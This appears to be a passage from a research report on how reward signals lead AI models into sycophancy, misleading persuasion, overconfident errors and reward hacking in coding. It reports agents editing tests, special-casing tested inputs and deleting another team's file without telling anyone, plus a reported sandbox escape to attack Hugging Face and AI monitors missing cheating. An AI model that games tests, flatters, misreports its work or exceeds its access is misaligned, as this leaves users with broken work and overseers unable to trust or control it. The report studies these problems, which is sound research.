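To see how often real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, selecting by the same reward reduced sycophancy and made answers more truthful.

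The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Developers must also identify which beliefs are false. They can do this for questions with recorded answers, but probably not for beliefs about a user's business plan.

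### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model offered uncritical praise for virtually any idea, and users complained that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail, adding that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

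OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

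A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. The frank answer leads by 0.1 points if the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, but raising that weight to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Thumbs ratings are also the kind of feedback that worries Shapira and colleagues, because the person judging the answer also wrote the prompt. But OpenAI gave no figures for the separate effect of each change, so the thumbs signal may have contributed less than people usually assume.

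Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned with tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

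The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, which is close to what the new signal had trained the model to achieve. Checking the hospital algorithm's scores against cost would have reassured a reviewer for the same reason. Only the expert testers, who applied a different standard, gave any warning.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

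OpenAI then changed its release checks. Problems with hallucination (plausible, confidently stated falsehoods), deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

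The first account also included a promise to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a click seconds after reading, because it leaves time for some bad advice to go wrong, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice for years. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem.

### Do evaluators approve more mistakes?

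Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days. Preference training can also do less visible harm by making wrong answers harder for evaluators to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on small language models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

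The researchers paid 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training. The training raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators approved these shares of the answers:

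| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the wrong answers were better argued. The earlier arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent (one began by defending one option and ended up supporting the other), and their invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The later arguments were more consistent, and one included made-up economic statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Evaluators spent about as long on the new answers as on the old ones, so carelessness does not explain the change.

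But the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward model for the story questions was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. For the chat model, the code cut off stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) after 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

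They then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and they gave both the chat model and the reward model the full story. Preference training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original setup.

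Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the corrected version's effect on false approvals is unknown. They also accept the general argument that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their results make it much less likely that the increases in the table are typical, and suggest that the effect depends on whether the judge can check an answer against the evidence. Being right is a good way to earn the reward if the judge can check, but otherwise the judge can only reward an answer for sounding right. Human raters can usually check only in part. The freelancers had the whole story, but they had three minutes for 5,000 tokens, which take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

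### A shopping assistant with no good news

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the customer no way to check the assistant's claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth. In a simulated shop, a customer wants a feature, such as 5G support, but can see only prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product confirms the feature, rules it out, or doesn't mention it. The paper compares a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after preference training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

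| Feature in the assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the most relevant to abstention. When information was missing, the assistant admitted it 62.3% of the time before training and only 9.7% afterward. Satisfaction rose sharply, with more than 80% of responses earning the top rating.

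The training seems to have changed the model's claims much more than its knowledge. The researchers estimated its internal probability that each statement was true by asking it a multiple-choice question, then measured how closely its claims followed those probabilities:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between internal probability and claim|

An index of 0 means the claims follow the probabilities exactly, and 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model could still largely detect whether the feature was there, but this had less influence on its statements to the customer. Statements that were literally true but misleading reduced the quality of customers' purchases nearly twice as much as before.

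The test was deliberately narrow, with training that rewarded only satisfaction at the moment of sale, whereas OpenAI combines several signals. A rating collected after the customer had unpacked the product would have lowered the reward for false claims. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, Liang and colleagues found that four kinds of misleading language became more frequent by only about 8% to 10%. Another language model did the labelling, and the people who checked its labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

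### Five base models and their tuned versions

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), which tested five base models and a tuned version of each on 22,267 factual questions. The models' developers had trained the tuned versions further to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. The paper measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 scores 0.956. Users never see this number, but software can use it to pass doubtful answers to a person.

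The table shows the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show what share of the answers at that confidence were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong above 95%, base | Wrong above 95%, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
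| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The increases of 10 to 35 times are somewhat misleading, because the tuned models were more confident about everything, including their correct answers. The last two columns are more useful to anyone relying on a model's confidence. When confidence was above 95%, fewer than 4% of the base models' answers were wrong, as should be the case for a calibrated system, compared with between a tenth and a quarter of the tuned models' answers.

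Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers for the user's turn and the model's, so the format might have caused the rise. Huang and colleagues therefore gave three tuned models the bare question. Mistral-7B still made 13.7 times as many confident errors as its base model, LLaMA-3-8B 6.0 times as many and Qwen3-8B 4.1 times as many. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts do not really support this. The format seems to matter too, because removing it eliminated about half of the additional errors for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The comparison was also uneven, since the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked.

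Some of the paper's tables also conflict. The base version of Mistral-7B makes 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. More importantly, tuning lowers accuracy in the main results but raises it in the appendix. So the exact multiples are doubtful, but confident errors rise steeply in every version of the comparison.

Asking again did not expose many of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers, with some randomness in word choice, to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong. For 68.4% of the errors, the model kept giving the same wrong name. A measure of disagreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones, barely above chance. The researchers also tried five fixes that need no retraining, but none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors without losing more than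 3% of the correct answers. A prompt that invited the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of the confident errors and about a third of the correct answers.

Human approval is only part of the cause. For one family built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the developers published the model after every stage of training, so the researchers could count confident errors at each:

- 63 for the base model
- 258 after supervised fine-tuning on example responses
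- 621 after preference training
- 852 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could verify

The first increase came before any preference training, and the last came from a reward based on correctness. Confident correct answers also became more common, rising from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions. A correctness reward that doesn't penalize wrong guesses has its own problems, which also arise with factual questions.

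### A limit on the margin

The preference training in that family used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model. DPO adjusts the chat model directly, so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If m is the size of that gain compared with the starting model, multiplied by a constant, the loss for a pair of answers is

loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

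The loss is 0.13 when m is 2, 0.018 when m is 4 and 0.0003 when m is 8. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it, as with cross-entropy for classifiers. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that lacks the relevant fact can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain.

Their fix caps m in the loss, so widening the gap beyond the cap doesn't lower the loss any further. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model was certain of its answer and falls towards 1.4 as its uncertainty grows, so training can't make the model highly confident in answers it was unsure of.

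They tested this on Mistral-7B by running DPO over the same data ten times. After the eighth pass, the model trained with standard DPO made 2,409 confident errors and the one trained with the bounded version made 1,559, or 35.3% fewer. Accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with the bound. But eight passes was a stress test, and after a single pass the reduction was only 2.4%. In single-pass tests on other starting models, the largest reduction was 10.8%. The starting model in the ten-pass run was already tuned and made 1,615 confident errors, so the bound mostly prevented new errors rather than removing existing ones. It seems to be a sensible precaution for long training runs but of little help in correcting models that are already overconfident.

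### Truthfulness and newer models

Preference training is a large part of why chat models answer questions at all, and it also removes many falsehoods, so these problems don't mean that developers should release base models instead. In the corrected version of the story experiment, a general reward model built from ordinary people's preferences was enough to raise accuracy by 23 percentage points. Raters catch many errors, particularly when they have the evidence and time to read it.

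The results of the September 2026 study may also not apply to the leading commercial models, which are thought to be far larger than the study's five pairs of models, with their 7 to 14 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the 14-billion-parameter model made more confident errors than the 8-billion one, so the problem shows no sign of shrinking with size over that narrow range. Developers of the largest models also use different mixtures of rewards, and they have changed them since 2025.

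Anthropic reports that sycophancy and hallucination are both "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. However, "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. This is plausibly a side effect of training against flattery, since a penalty for praising bad ideas can also discourage praise for good ones. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, but a model that flatters less when it detects a test would score well while still flattering its users.

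## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tries again when something fails. Developers can train it without asking people which answer they prefer, because a computer can check the code by running automatic tests. This avoids one problem with rewarding human approval, since a persuasive explanation doesn't help code pass a test. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to write down, so code can pass all of them and still fail in use. The agent can truthfully report that every test passes, and the user may take this to mean that the code works.

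### Tests as a grade and as a reward

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with a recorded answer. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, uses such tests to grade models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the patch fixes the problem, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that it has not broken anything that used to work.

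Training can use the same kind of check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small open models on 1,461 problems from programming contests. The reward was for passing the tests, with an extra component for laying out the reasoning in the right format. They used a common method, group relative policy optimisation, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better attempts more likely:

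advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and two fail and earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −1. Training reinforces both passing programs equally, even if one solves the problem and the other handles only the tested inputs. If all four attempts pass, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even if all four programs are wrong.

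The researchers also had a stricter checker, which they used to find programs that passed the ordinary tests without deserving to. They used it only for auditing, so its results did not affect the rewards during training. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem usually called *reward hacking*.

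Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers in open-source projects often write tests to check one specific change, not to define what any valid solution must do. Such tests can fail a patch that solves the problem differently.

### Three tests for leap years

Suppose a user asks for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and supplies three tests: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, and 2023 is not. The agent delivers this:

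```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

It adds the message "I've implemented `is_leap`, and all three tests pass." The message is true, but the function returns "false" for 2028 and every later leap year. Here is how the function compares with two other programs over the 400 years from 2000 to 2399.

| Program | Tests passed | Years it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True only for 2000 and 2024 | 3 of 3 | 95 |
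| True if the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Full rule, which excludes century years not divisible by 400 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

All three programs earn the same reward. The second looks like an honest mistake and would work until 2100. A test for 2100 would catch it, but the useless first program would still pass because 2100 is not on its list.

Hidden tests are better at catching memorised answers. If a grader checked ten years chosen at random from the 400, the first program would pass only about 7% of the time. The second would pass about 93% of the time, so catching it takes someone who knows about century years.

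### What Codex could have written

Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for completing code, was trained to imitate code rather than to pass tests. It learned to predict the next piece of text in code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex produced more bugs when its prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained good code, even when told to write correct code. This is sensible imitation, since a file with mistakes at the top probably has more further down, but programmers usually want correct code even when their own has mistakes.

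The researchers asked two questions to tell a wrong objective from a lack of ability:

- Can the model write better code? Its results with good prompts showed that it could.
- Can it tell when the user wants better code? The researchers had given an explicit instruction, and they assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise it.

They answered yes to both and concluded that Codex was misaligned, meaning that it could do what its users wanted but didn't. The second answer is weaker because they assumed it instead of measuring it.

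The researchers also considered whether the buggy prompts might have been so unlike the training data that they confused Codex and left it unable to write good code. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that should be common there, such as counting one step too far. If they were right, the repair test suggests that the objective was at fault, because training on more code from GitHub would only have made Codex better at imitation.

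A later experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models on completing partly written programs. They solved 41.1% to 54.9% of one set of problems when the starting code was sound, 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug, and 3.9% to 9.3% when they were given no starting code. The models could barely solve the problems without help, so lack of ability explains much of the failure. Still, they would have done better by ignoring the buggy code. The researchers suspect that the models overlooked small changes to familiar code, and that they had rarely seen code that works around a bug because good programs seldom include it. If so, part of the problem is a data mismatch.

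### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers of open-source projects review each patch and decide whether to merge it. Their standard is closer to what users want than a set of tests is. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers.

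The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. To measure how much their judgements varied, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

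Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, but that code may still work. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, and those are confident errors. The gap therefore overstates how often passing code fails. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so objections to final details don't explain the whole gap.

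The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. METR also found that maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this evidence is weak. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points and could easily be chance. Models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

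These failures did not require cheating, because the tests checked less than a maintainer does. In the benchmark's standard procedure, the model works from the code and the problem description, so it has no expected answers to copy.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

Cheating is harder to measure, because a program that passes by a trick gets the same score as one that works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this with tasks that no honest solution could pass. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks to conflict with the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. For example, a leap-year test might require 2023 to be a leap year. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so 2023 would have to be both a leap year and not a leap year.

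The benchmark has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter ones based on programming contests, each in both versions. Under the main instructions, models had to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so the ideal pass rate was zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave special treatment to the tested cases.

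Any code that passes violates the specification, but the model didn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated settings, but a test required the old setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model they used to detect cheating, accepted the explanation. The AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

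The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting contest tasks, the loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with this prompt, but only 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop if it found a faulty test. For o3, the strict prompt reduced cheating from more than 85% to 33%. Performance on the original tasks did not change significantly. The strict prompt helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with it and 66% with a looser prompt.

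Letting the models abstain helped much more on those tasks. In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When the researchers let models end the task and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up. Allowing models to abstain slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

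Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks, but they could still write code that recognised the tests.

### Larger programs

A person can read a short function and spot a list of memorised answers. That is much harder in a program of 25,000 lines, where a developer may have little to go on except the test report. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. The researchers kept back other tests that used the same features together, as real users would. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or filtering alone, and a hidden one might check both in the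 same query. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but the models differed widely on the hidden tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and often made the worst cases worse.

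Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent was plainly gaming the tests when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible ones. But an agent that builds every feature in good faith and can't make them work together would also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of ability were a large part of the cause. Researchers could separate gaming from lack of ability by checking, as in the Codex experiment, whether the same model builds a sounder program under different instructions. The user gets a broken program that passes the visible tests either way, but stricter rewards would improve a model that was cutting corners more than one that was already doing its best.

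*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from contest problems, found hidden tests much less useful, since they added little to a language model judge that was already very good at detecting clear-cut cheating. The results are compatible because contest programs are short, so memorised answers are easy to see and there are few features that can fail to work together.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

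How often agents cheat varies widely among current models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for several models that the tracker's front page omits.

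| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

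The tracker counts gaming tests, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An omission like this can leave a user believing that the job went well. But the table gives rates of cheating, not of false reports of success, and an agent that admits to cheating has not made a confident error.

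The spread in cheating rates is good evidence that rewarding models for passing tests doesn't have to produce agents that cheat often. Tests are a convenient reward for code, so the developers at both ends of the table probably use them. Models from the same company also differ. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's rates ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that one Claude model never took them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives every model the same tools and instructions and attributes the remaining differences in behaviour to training. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which part of the training matters. The developers whose models cheat less may have written stricter tests, penalised cheating when they caught it, or added separate training in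 honesty.

The incentive to cheat is harder to remove. Any fixed set of tests gives the same reward to a program that works and one that works only on the tests, so someone has to check each new training task for shortcuts. A model with a low measured rate of cheating may have learned to avoid only the kinds its developer knew about. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its low figures more credible. But these figures are averages over 25 scenarios, and a model might behave differently in others.

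How often a model cheats when working alone may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

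Cheating can also do damage outside the task. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some had been looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Evidence from everyday use is much less precise. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and there is no count of the jobs that went well, so they can't be turned into a rate. They also leave out users who never noticed a problem.

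## Factual questions the model cannot answer

A chat model that answers a factual question from memory cannot test its answer the way a coding agent can test a program by running it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (one real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none of them answered "I don't know".

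The article appeared in *Nature* after a 2025 preprint, and three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. It explains such hallucinations in two parts. First, a model that learns to predict the next word will produce some falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Second, later training could remove these falsehoods, but most tests of language models score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to keep models that guess. The first part is a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives, supported by less direct evidence.

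### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The proof compares writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. The plausible texts on a subject consist of V valid ones and E errors. A base model assigns every text a probability, and its generative error rate is the chance that a text it writes is an error.

The same model can act as a judge. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. The judge's test consists half of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half of errors picked uniformly at random. The misclassification rate is the share of this test that the judge gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that

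generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real texts above the 1/E line and the share of the model's own texts above it. If 70% of real texts lie above the line but 60% of the model's do, δ is 0.1.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a judge can make:

- It accepts a false text. The model must then write that text with a probability above 1/E, while the text makes up only half of 1/E of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.
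- It rejects a true text. The model then gives that text very little probability. But a calibrated model puts the right total probability on all the texts below the line, and the true ones there can hold at most V/E of it between them. The rest must go to false texts.

δ should be small in a base model. If the texts above the line had too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, and gradient descent should make that change. A small δ is a weak condition because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet it, even if it had learned nothing.

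The theorem links hallucination to the ordinary reasons why classifiers fail. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell words. But some facts have no pattern to learn, and some models can't represent the patterns that exist. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. Kalai and colleagues show that it must be wrong at least half the time over this sentence and the matching one that begins with "He", however much text it was trained on.

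### Birthdays

A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, four give a film star's, and two come from obituaries of people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. The *singleton rate*, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is 20%.

Suppose one in five birthday statements in the training data concerns a person whose birthday appears there only once. Alan Turing found that this share estimates how often the next draw from the same source will be something new, so about one in five further birthday statements should concern a person whose birthday is not in the training data. A calibrated base model writes such statements about as often as people do, but it can only guess among 365 dates for each of these people, and 364 of them are wrong. About 20% of its birthday statements will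 therefore be false.

The unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. The number of birthdays that appear there once only provides an estimate of how many such people there are, and a model that memorized all of those birthdays would still make the errors.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues proved that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

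Here s is the singleton rate, E is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. They also proved that when every question has the same number of wrong answers, some calibrated model does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

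| Training examples | Every model's error rate is at least | The best calibrated model's is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is therefore a good approximation only for very large datasets, such as those used to train language models.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, since the model has no information about them. No training method can then do better than chance on them. A model can nearly reach the lower limit by memorising every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as real text does and otherwise picks a random date.

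That model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough. "I don't know" is a valid reply under the theorem. If people in the training data answer half of birthday questions that way, a base model learns to do so half the time. It still invents dates the other half of the time when asked about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned.

In this idealised setting, the base model's internal confidence is low, because it gives each possible date a probability of about 0.3%. A program that could read this probability could flag the answer as a guess, but a reader sees only an ordinary sentence with a date in it.

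The wrong date is a data mismatch by the repair test, because adding the person's birthday to the training set would fix it. The model shows no doubt because of its objective, next-word prediction, which rewards it for imitating people who knew the date.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes training data without errors, but real data contain many, and a model can repeat them. It also assumes that the training examples look like questions and answers, in the same proportions as the questions the model will later receive. Kalai and colleagues call this second assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect even more errors when it fails. But a model will make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests if users ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the data.

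The bound on arbitrary facts also requires that the facts follow no pattern and that each question have many possible wrong answers. A person's name is often a clue to where they were born, so a guess at a birthplace can be much better than random. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the 2/E term is 2, and the bound guarantees nothing.

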